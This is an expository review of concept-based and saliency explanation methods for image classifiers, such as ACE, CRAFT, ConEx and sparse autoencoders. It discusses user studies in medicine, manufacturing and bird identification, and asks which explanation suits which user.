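TCAV can only test concepts the user thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) describes ACE, a method that looks for concepts automatically. ACE takes 50 pictures of one class and cuts each into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture objects, parts and textures. That gives about 7,250 pieces. ACE enlarges each piece to the size of a full picture, runs it through the network, and groups pieces with similar activations. It then discards pieces that fit their group poorly, treats each remaining group as a concept, and calculates each concept's TCAV score.

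Some results would have been hard to guess. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. Developers hope to get this kind of discovery from an explanation, because it suggests that the network may fail on pictures of a ball without players.

To test whether the concepts were enough for the network to recognize a class, the researchers scattered pieces of the class's four most important concepts at random on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly. Pieces of zebra skin were enough for it to label a collage "zebra", without any legs or head. In a test with real pictures, restoring only the five most important concepts brought accuracy back to about 80% of its original level.

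Thirty people tested whether the groups made sense. Shown six pieces, they picked the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less when describing a group in one word, with an average of 56% choosing the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The user therefore still has to decide what the pieces in a group have in common. If all the jerseys in a group are yellow, the network might respond to the colour, the folds of the cloth or the lettering.

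ACE can also leave out what determines a particular prediction. It is designed to discard things that appear in few pictures, such as a patch of grass beside one police van. That makes sense for describing a typical police van. But if a ruler appeared in one of 50 skin photographs and caused a wrong diagnosis, ACE would probably discard it.

### CRAFT adds the places back

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues criticise ACE for assigning each image piece to only one concept and for filling the space around irregular pieces with an artificial background. Their method uses rectangular crops instead. It starts with pictures that the network assigned to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network, not the true labels.

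CRAFT puts the activations of all the crops into a table $A$, with one row per crop, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, which is a pattern of activations. Each row of $U$ shows how much of each concept one crop contains. For example, a crop of a chainsaw in a forest might contain a lot of "saw blade" and a little "vegetation". If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the procedure at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged those things.

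To score the concepts, CRAFT multiplies their amounts by random numbers $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and records how much the network's output $Y$ varies. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the expected share of this variation that remains when all the other concepts stay fixed:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid \text{all } M_j,\ j \ne i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

This covers larger changes than TCAV's tiny step. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the output fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. But like Shapley values, the indices can be the same for AND and OR. A smooth version of AND for two concepts is $M_1M_2$, and a smooth version of OR is $1-(1-M_1)(1-M_2)$. Each concept has an index of 4/7 in both cases. The index also has no sign, so a concept that counts against the class can score as highly as one that counts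 for it.

CRAFT then traces each concept back to the pixels and draws a separate heat map for it. In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heat map showed where the important pixels were. CRAFT found two concepts, which Fel and colleagues interpret as dirt and ski trousers, both common in pictures of people shovelling. CRAFT shows crops that contain a lot of each concept, and a person has to name the concept.

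### What people learned from the concepts

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT and ACE with Colin and colleagues' procedure, in which people predict a classifier's labels for new pictures without seeing explanations. The table shows utility, where 1 means the explanations made no difference.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heat maps | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
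| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT clearly succeeded on the huskies and wolves. In the last round, people who had trained with it predicted 95.5% of the labels correctly, about 11 percentage points more than people who had trained with Grad-CAM. On the leaves, CRAFT beat having no explanation but was only slightly ahead of the plain gradient, which had a utility of 1.13.

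The husky task gives better evidence about the value of concepts themselves than the middle column of results does. Without maps, CRAFT's concepts were about as useful as Grad-CAM, and adding the maps raised utility from 1.38 to 1.53. ACE, which also finds concepts, did worse than Grad-CAM. So the gain came from combining CRAFT's way of finding concepts with maps of where they appear, and showing concepts instead of locations would have helped little.

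The heat-map figures are identical to those in the earlier study, so Fel and colleagues seem to have compared new participants with the groups from that study. Differences between the new and earlier participants could explain a small gap, such as the one on the leaves, but could hardly explain the large one on the huskies.

CRAFT's most informative failure is on the foxes. It was designed to show what the network detects as well as where, yet people who trained with it got 49.4% of the last round right, compared with 58.8% for those who trained without explanations. Both possible reasons for the heat maps' failure could apply here too. The crops of the two foxes may look too alike, or the network's mistakes may follow no simple rule.

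In a separate test, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 lay people tried to find the odd one out among five crops. The experts succeeded 70% of the time and the lay people 61%. These rates rose to 75% and 67% when CRAFT had split the concepts into finer ones, though the increase was statistically significant only for the lay people. All these rates are far below ACE's 99%, but the tests differed in difficulty, since CRAFT's odd crop always came from another concept of the same class.

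### Concepts suggested by a language model

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) first have GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, list visible attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears", "black nose" and "friendly expression" for "golden retriever". A segmentation program then looks for each attribute in pictures of the class and outlines it. The method keeps an attribute only if the program finds it in at least 15% of the pictures and it passes a test of how well the outlines cover the object.

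The concept vector is the average activation of 100 outlined examples of the concept minus the average for 100 examples of other concepts. ConEx uses it to map where the network responds to the concept and multiplies this map by an ordinary heat map for the class. It then removes the concept's region from the picture and weights the concept by the relative drop in the class probability. The user gets a heat map whose parts have names, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill.

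Fifty-eight people compared ConEx with ACE and a third method, MCD. They saw a picture with one highlighted concept and chose which of five sets of examples from the same class matched it.

| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 58.5% | 34.3% | 72.1% |
| Concepts that people found recognisable | 49.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Similarity of different people's descriptions of a concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
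| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

People found ConEx's concepts easier to recognise and tell apart. But the study did not ask them to predict the classifier's output, so it doesn't show that they understood the classifier better. Clearly drawn beaks, wings and tails would do well in this test even if the network recognised the bird by the branch it was sitting on. The study also did not compare the concepts with ordinary heat maps.

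ConEx is poorly suited to finding that kind of fault. A language model prompted about wolves will produce ears and fur more readily than snow, and the test of how well concepts cover the object disfavors anything in the background. Elisha and colleagues hope that concepts aligned with human ideas can reduce the influence of spurious correlations. But reducing that influence in an explanation would be harmful if the classifier relied on those correlations, because the developer would see a sensible list of body parts and miss the snow. They do warn that biases in the language model could carry over into the explanations.

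On faithfulness tests, ConEx did better than the pixel methods. For one ImageNet network, its insertion score was 59.1 and its deletion score 8.5, compared with 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. These tests show whether the map marks influential places, but not whether the words are right, because removing a yellow beak removes its shape as well as its colour. Elisha and colleagues could test whether yellow matters by recolouring the beak without changing its shape.

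In *Latent SHAP*, Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) give Shapley values to named attributes. For a classifier that rates the attractiveness of faces, they learned little from a pixel map of a face but found scores for "smiling", "arched eyebrows" and "wearing earrings" easy to read. Calculating such values exactly would require a program that can remove a smile from a photograph without changing anything else. Latent SHAP avoids the need for such a program by estimating the classifier's output for each combination of attributes from altered pictures with similar attributes. If people with earrings also tend to wear make-up, the score for earrings may include some of the effect of the make-up. Bitton and colleagues checked the method's accuracy numerically only on artificial data with eight features, and judged the face explanations by eye.

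### Does the problem of number return?

Naming concepts doesn't guarantee a short explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of the label "bedroom" with 37 weighted concepts, more than their proposed limit of 32. Its weights include +4.2 for bed, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for sofa. Every word is familiar, but it is still hard to see why sky should count toward a bedroom, or to add up 37 terms.

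ConEx finds 3,602 concepts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes (an appendix gives 4,602), only a few per class. When Elisha and colleagues made its filters stricter, 1,022 concepts remained and the insertion score, a measure of faithfulness, fell to 57.4. Looser filters left 5,835 concepts and lowered the score to 56.8, probably because many of the extra concepts were noise.

Sparse autoencoders take the opposite approach and produce a very large set of features. They address the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation for this is that a network stores more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe how a sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It turns the activations $e$ of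 one image patch into a longer list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad e \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ so that the copy is accurate while few entries of $z$ are active. Each entry is a candidate concept. If a layer has 768 activations per patch and the list is eight times as long, there are 6,144 candidates. A person would need over 100 hours to spend one minute on each.

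Explaining one patch would involve far fewer than all 6,144 features, because most entries are zero. But a picture may have 196 patches with different active features, and a developer looking for an unsuspected fault can't know in advance which features to inspect. The features also come without names.

### Do the features mean anything to people?

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds the activations, how few features are active, and how distinct their directions are. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that none of this guarantees a meaning that people would recognise. They tested the point with a score that they adapted from work on language models:

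1. A captioning model describes each part of a picture in words.
2. A language model reads the captions for five pictures that strongly activate a feature, together with the activation in each part, and writes what the feature seems to respond to.
3. A language model gets this description and the captions for ten new pictures, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones. It predicts the activation in each part.
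4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

This is forward simulation with a language model in place of a person. Chiaburu and colleagues also ran a user study to validate it. They found that the established measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with the new score. So a developer who picks the autoencoder that scores best on one measure can't assume its features are the easiest to understand.

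The new score has a limitation too, because the language models work only from captions. If a feature responds to film grain and the captions never mention grain, the description can't be right. A low score might then mean that the captions were poor, even if a person could recognise the feature at a glance.

Chiaburu and colleagues describe the wider evidence as inconclusive. Some studies found sparse features more interpretable than neurons, while others found sparse features unstable. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It identifies interpretable features in several types of vision model and uses some of them to steer an image generator's output.

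Steering matters because it tests cause and effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a feature's strongest examples can look coherent even if the feature doesn't influence the model's output. A feature that responds to propellers in every picture may not affect how the network labels aircraft. To find out, a developer has to change the feature's value and see whether the label changes.

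### Networks that have to use concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids this uncertainty by building the concepts into the network. Its first half calculates a value for each concept, such as "yellow belly", and its second half predicts the label from those values alone. If the second half is a weighted sum, the score of class $c$ is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\,z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the value of concept $k$. A user can set "yellow belly" to zero and see whether the predicted species changes. Because the label depends on nothing else, the list of concepts can't omit an input to the second half.

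The sum can still be too long to read, so a developer may limit each class to a few concepts with non-zero weights, say five. This can reduce accuracy because five concepts may not be enough to separate two similar gulls, and the first half of the model may not recognise the concepts reliably. If it detects each of the five correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right in only 59% of pictures. The final label can still be correct despite some mistakes, but it is based only on these concepts.

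The second danger is realistic. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that in a well-known collection of bird photographs used to train bottleneck models, the concepts were much harder to learn than the species. ACE's results give a rough idea of the first danger. Restoring five concepts recovered only about 80% of an ordinary network's accuracy, although a network trained from the start to use five concepts might lose less.

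A bottleneck also doesn't guarantee that its names are accurate. The first half calculates the value for "yellow belly" from the whole picture. If training rewards correct labels, that value can also carry other information that helps predict the label, such as whether there is water in the background. This problem is known as leakage. A user who saw a high value for "yellow belly" would have no reason to suspect that water had contributed to it. Comparing photographs with the same belly but different backgrounds would reveal the problem.

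### Explanations in full sentences

Sentences can express things that no list of scores can. "The network predicts 'cancer' if the image shows either the mole or the ruler" describes an OR, which Shapley values and Sobol indices can't distinguish from an AND. A sentence can also describe blur or a sepia tint as easily as an ear, and most people can read one without training.

It is hard to ensure that an explanation in words describes what the classifier did. If a developer shows a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts pictures) a husky in the snow and asks why another network called it a wolf, the model has access to the picture and the label but not to the network's calculations. It may output "pointed ears and grey fur" because people describe wolves that way. That answer would sound just as convincing if the network had used the snow. Asking a vision-language model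 to explain its own label has the same problem, because the model generates the reason as more text, and nothing ensures that this text describes how it arrived at the label.

The description of a sparse feature is based on better evidence, because the language model that writes it is shown when the feature was active. Chiaburu and colleagues' score then checks the description against new pictures. But a high score shows only that the description matches the feature, not that the feature affected the label.

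## What should an explanation of a vision model show, and to whom?

An explanation should show what its user needs for the next decision, which differs for a radiologist, a birdwatcher and a developer. The radiologist has to accept or reject one diagnosis. The birdwatcher wants to know which of two similar species is in the photograph, and perhaps how to tell them apart next time. The developer wants to know which future pictures the model will get wrong. The designer must therefore choose the question the explanation answers, the unit of attribution, how many units to show at first, whether the user can ask for more, and how to test the result.

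### Why this class, or why this class and not that one?

Most heat maps show only what supports the predicted class. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that users often want to know something else. They sort users' questions by whether they include a comparison and by whether they concern a single class or a group of classes.

| | Single class | Group of classes |
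|---|---|---|
| No comparison | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| Comparison | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

Some questions combine the two levels, such as "Why sports car and not other cars?". The same evidence can help answer one question but not another. Fur texture, for example, helps to separate a husky from a shih-tzu, but it does not explain why the picture shows a dog rather than a cat. A user who sees fur highlighted on a map can't tell which question the map is meant to address, so the software should at least display that question next to the map.

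The comparison changes the mathematics as well as the wording. With the softmax function, the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{P_A}{P_B} = e^{S_A - S_B}.$$

An explanation of "why A and not B?" can divide up the score difference $S_A - S_B$ instead of $S_A$. If four legs add 3 to both the husky and shih-tzu scores, they matter for "why husky?" but contribute nothing to the difference. Subtracting the scores removes evidence that the two classes share, which is usually most of the evidence when they look alike.

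Elisha and colleagues adapt existing methods to these questions and propose a deletion test for each. To test a map of why the model favours class $B$ over class $A$, they black out the 10% of pixels the map ranks highest, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they record $P_A - P_B$, which should rise if the map is good. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 network and ImageNet pictures, the average result was 22.6 for one class against another, 4.5 for one class against the rest of its group, 42.6 for a whole group, and 32.5 for one group against another.

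They conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes. That may be true, but these numbers can't establish it because each comes from a different formula with a different possible range. For example, the test for a whole group averages the fall in probability over at least five classes. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the average fall can't exceed 20 percentage points, and the published values of over 40 must be on some other scale. Comparing methods on the same question is safer. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which three of the four researchers had helped to develop, got the best results in those comparisons.

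None of these tests involved people. The distinction between the questions is sound without user tests, but we don't yet know how much better users do with a map that answers the right question.

### When marking a place is enough

A heat map that only marks a place is enough when the user can look there and judge what they see. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects, with about ten seconds for each. All of them saw a model's quality score between 0 and 100, and some, chosen at random, also saw a heat map marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either a model's score alone or a score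 and a heat map.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory workers: defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Factory workers: wrong model answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: X-rays with lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Radiologists: wrong model answers overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

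Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective items and the share of sound items that people classify correctly. The workers took about five seconds per board with or without the map. People without factory experience who did the same task online also improved, by 6.3 percentage points.

A missing component is easy to recognise once you look at the right spot, so the map doesn't have to identify what is wrong. Senoner and colleagues write that the map adds no information from the AI's perspective, because the score is the same. But it shows the worker where to look, and finding a small defect in a crowded picture within ten seconds may be the hardest part of the job.

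The radiologists also did better with the map, but only because they raised fewer false alarms. They found no more lesions. They also overruled slightly fewer of the model's mistakes, which doesn't fit the researchers' general explanation that heat maps help experts both to follow correct advice and to reject wrong advice. But there is little evidence on mistakes in either experiment because, judging by the published accuracy figures, the model was wrong on only five pictures in each.

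Other doctors have gained less. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad heat maps as well. Most of the improvement came from the prediction. When the maps made surgeons change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong. SmoothGrad maps are usually more speckled than the factory's maps, and they mark what influenced a prediction rather than where something looks abnormal. Either difference could explain the smaller benefit.

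### A box makes both good and bad advice more convincing

In 2022, researchers gave 220 physicians in the United States eight chest X-rays each, with advice that seemed to come from an AI system. Six of the eight suggestions were correct. With each suggestion, some physicians saw a box around the relevant area of the X-ray. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis and read that the system had found the two pictures similar. The researchers called the boxes local explanations and the typical X-rays global ones.

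When the advice was correct, physicians shown boxes made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown typical examples. The physicians shown boxes also spent less time on the advice, 19.0 seconds instead of 22.7. When the advice was wrong, physicians shown boxes were right only 23.6% of the time and the others 26.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

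Physicians with boxes agreed with the advice faster whether it was right or wrong. A box tells them where to look, and a doctor who finds something suspicious there may stop looking elsewhere. If we take both differences in accuracy at face value, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses overall as long as the system is right more than a quarter of the time:

$$7.5\,p > 2.5\,(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > 0.25,$$

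where $p$ is the share of correct advice. This counts every error equally, however, and a hospital may care much more about a missed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) than about a false alarm.

The physicians did not notice the effect, and their ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between boxes and examples. The benefit of the boxes also depended on the physician's specialty and the system's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes if the stated confidence was low, while doctors from internal and emergency medicine did better with them if it was high. One display may therefore not suit both groups.

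Three radiologists prepared the explanations by hand, so the experiment is evidence about good boxes but not about heat maps. It also had no group that received advice without an explanation, so boxes might be better than typical examples but no better than giving no explanation.

### When the user also needs to know what is there

Highlighting a region of the image is not enough to explain a prediction if the region contains several possible reasons for it, as the ears of the two foxes did. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person's teeth, which might suggest "young adult" because they are white or because the person is smiling.

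Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that this ambiguity is more serious in medicine. Suppose a map marks the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a sign of cancer there will assume that the system used it, although the system may have used something else in the same area, such as a surgeon's pen mark. The map then seems to confirm what the dermatologist already believes. If the dermatologist finds nothing there, the map gives no clue to what the system responded to.

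Their system instead names established signs of melanoma and marks where each one is. It learned the signs from pictures that dermatologists had annotated, so it uses their terms. It increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, compared with a system that gave only a diagnosis. A later study, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, gives the number of participating clinicians as 116.

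Confidence and trust can rise without diagnosis improving, so the follow-up study measured accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 pictures of melanomas and harmless moles while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the system's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw the named signs and their locations. If half of the pictures showed melanomas, the gain is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

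Even this small gain may not be due to the explanations. The dermatologists diagnosed the pictures first without explanations and then again with them, so the second look alone could have helped. Nobody saw the marked regions without the names, so we can't tell whether adding the names helped more than the marked regions alone.

Named features can also make a wrong prediction more believable. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiology experts saw predictions with scores for visual attributes and example pictures. They trusted wrong predictions more when the model explained them, though six people are too few for a reliable estimate. In a larger survey, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 physicians to compare several kinds of explanation.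 The physicians rated a box combined with a written report highest for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But across all the kinds tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

A doctor who can check a named sign against the picture has some protection from this. If the system reports an irregular border and the border is smooth, the doctor can see the mistake. Someone who doesn't know what an irregular border looks like can't make that check and has to rely on the system.

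### A constructed example with two woodpeckers

In interviews published in 2023, 20 users of Merlin, a bird-identification app, were more interested in practical help than in technical details about the model. They wanted explanations to help them judge when to trust the app, learn to identify birds, take better photographs and send useful feedback to the developers. They preferred explanations that refer to parts of the bird, as a person explaining an identification would. These were stated preferences, so the interviews don't show which explanation would work best.

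The following example and its scores are invented. Downy and hairy woodpeckers are North American birds with nearly the same black and white plumage. The hairy woodpecker's bill is almost as long as its head, while the downy's is much shorter. The downy's white outer tail feathers usually have dark spots, which the hairy's lack. A user photographs a downy woodpecker holding a thin twig in line with its bill, and the app labels the bird "hairy woodpecker".

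Assume that both class scores are zero on the baseline and that the effects of the regions simply add up. The regions then contribute as follows:

| Region | To the "hairy" score | To the "downy" score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Body and wings | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Tail | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |

A pixel map for "hairy woodpecker" shows the user a bright head, a fairly bright body and a dull tail. They can predict that the app would probably still give this label if the background changed, because the map is dark there. But they can't predict what would change the label to "downy woodpecker", since both species have a head and a body.

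Three scored regions would give the user 3.0 for the head, 2.5 for the body and 0.5 for the tail. These numbers are more exact, and the user could predict from them that hiding the head would lower the "hairy" score to 3.0. But the user would also expect the body to matter almost as much as the head for the label, which is wrong. Hiding the body lowers the "hairy" and "downy" scores by 2.5 each, so "hairy" stays ahead by 1.0. Hiding the head leaves "hairy" at 3.0 and "downy" at 3.5, so the label changes.

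The third explanation answers the question "why hairy and not downy?" with two named concepts, "long bill" at +1.5 and "spotted outer tail feathers" at −0.5. The user can predict that the app would choose "downy" if the bill looked as short as it really is, because the difference would fall from +1.0 to −0.5. They can also predict that the app might make the same mistake with other downy woodpeckers that have something in their bills. A user who looks at the bill again may notice the twig and reject the label.

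| Explanation | What the user can predict | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel map for "hairy" | The background hardly matters | What separates the two species |
| Three scored regions for "hairy" | How far the hairy score falls without each region | Whether the label changes, and what matters about the head |
| Two named concepts with a contrast | A shorter-looking bill changes the label | Whether the concept "long bill" really measures length |

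A beginner may not know how long the bill should be, so the app should show a typical head of each species next to the photograph. The example also depends on the concepts being named correctly. If the concept called "long bill" actually responds to any thin dark line near the head, the user's prediction will be wrong for a bird in front of a bare branch. The developer can test this by editing the branch out of the photograph, then drawing a similar line behind the head without changing the bill.

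Some of the advantage comes from contrasting the two species. Even without names, a map of the three differences would have shown that the head favours "hairy" and that the body is irrelevant. The user could see from this which region decides between the species, but the names also help them know what to check there.

### How much to show at first

Two concepts are enough for the woodpeckers because they account for the whole difference between the two scores. A real explanation also has many smaller contributions, so the designer has to decide how many to show. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, draws on Tim Miller's account of how people explain things to one another, which says that people select a few of the many possible causes and that the choice depends on whom they are talking to.

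A designer who uses complete scores can shorten the list without hiding how much is missing. After the two or three largest items, the display can add one line for everything else that favours the label and another for everything else that counts against it. A single line for the remainder would show contributions of +4 and −4 as zero. If the remainder is larger than the gap between the two classes, the user knows that the short list isn't enough to determine which class scores higher.

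Designers of medical tools have also limited how much an explanation shows. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, ophthalmologists screening for diabetic retinopathy saw at most 12 boxes, drawn around the parts of the retina with the most evidence for disease. The researchers warned them that some boxes might contain healthy tissue. Six ophthalmologists took part, three of whom were also authors of the study. Because the study used only this one limit, it doesn't show whether four boxes would have worked better.

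Users can also control how much they see. In *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians valued being able to switch a heat map on and off over a chest X-ray and to compare several X-rays side by side. Switching the map off lets them examine the tissue under the colours. Comparing X-rays helped them judge whether the tool consistently marked the same kinds of things, which a single map can't show. Several said they would need to use the tool for longer before deciding how much to trust it.

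A designer could also hide the explanation until the user has made a first judgement. This would take some time, but it might make users less likely to be misled by a convincing box around the wrong place. The experiment with 220 physicians doesn't show whether it would, because all of them looked at the X-ray before they saw the advice and most still followed the wrong suggestions.

### Test the decision that the user has to make

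An explanation meant for doctors should improve their diagnoses more than the model's prediction alone does. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a weaker test, which compared explanations with no help at all. Three radiologists assessed 912 scans unaided and then again with Grad-CAM maps, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The improvement could have come from the explanation, but also from seeing the scans a second time or from learning the model's prediction, which a map of a suspected tumour reveals.

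*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* uses a design that separates these effects better. Participants look at 18 photographs of faces and decide whether each person has one of five genetic syndromes. They answer once without help and again after seeing the model's prediction. One group gets only the prediction, while the other also gets heat maps and scores for regions of the face. Both groups get a second look and a prediction, so if one improves more than the other, the difference is probably due to the explanation.

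If the user's task is to decide when to rely on the model, the test should measure whether people can predict its answers and tell right ones from wrong ones. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this on a system that diagnoses pneumothorax. They explained its decisions with example pictures chosen by a mathematical model of how people learn. Medical experts who saw these explanations successfully predicted the system's diagnoses. They were also more likely to approve its answer when it was right than when it was wrong, a difference that the trust ratings in other studies don't measure.

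A test also needs enough wrong predictions. With five mistakes among 50 X-rays, or two among eight, researchers can measure the benefit of following good advice much more precisely than the harm of following bad advice. Raising the share of mistakes makes the model seem less reliable than it is, so people may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Researchers can avoid this by showing people more pictures at the original error rate, although doctors may not have time to review them.

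### The developer who looks for faults

A developer can run the model as often as necessary and doesn't have to decide about any single picture. There is a serious argument that heat maps are of little use to developers. A map shows only which parts of a picture influenced the output, so it can't reveal much about pictures unlike those the developer already has. For the pictures they have, the developer could just look at the model's answers and work out which features go with which mistakes.

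A benchmark of 16 attribution methods seems to support this argument. Researchers planted a fault in image classifiers so that a particular pattern in a picture triggered a wrong label. Because they knew where the pattern was, they could measure how far each heat map differed from a map of the pattern's true location. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except occlusion, the old method of Zeiler and Fergus, nearly always did worse than a blank map.

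An importance map can score worse than a blank map and still lead a developer to the fault. The measure averages the error over all pixels, and a small trigger leaves most of the true map at zero, so a blank map has little error. A map that marks the trigger clearly can score worse than the blank one if it also has faint noise everywhere. A single bright pixel on the trigger, with no noise elsewhere, would score better. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the maps are noisy, but weaker evidence that they are useless.

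The claim that developers could do just as well by looking at examples is easier to test. The best evidence against it is the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues, in which people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's answers much better than people who had seen only the same pictures and labels. But the maps did not help with the foxes, and Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found that similar training pictures helped at least as much as heat maps on ordinary photographs.

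Longo and colleagues mention a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark that appeared in many of the horse pictures. A developer could easily miss this fault without a heat map. If the test pictures come from the same collection, they contain the watermark too, so the classifier labels them correctly and its mistakes don't reveal the problem. A developer who looks at the photographs will probably look at the horses. A bright corner on a heat map draws attention to the watermark, and the developer can then remove it from a few pictures to check whether the label depends on it.

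This answers the argument only for faults that are tied to a particular part of an image and appear in the developer's own images. Supporters of the argument also accept that, in one case outside vision, scores for individual words helped people find inputs that fooled a language classifier, though this took a lot of human work.

A developer therefore needs a different display from a doctor or a birdwatcher. In the woodpecker example, the app's user needs one contrast for one photograph. The developer needs to know how often the app makes the mistake, so they should collect photographs of downy woodpeckers with and without objects in their bills and compare the error rates. Heat maps of the wrongly labelled birds can suggest that the bill is worth testing. But if all the photographs were taken in daylight, heat maps of them can't show what the app does at dusk, so the developer also needs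 photographs taken then.
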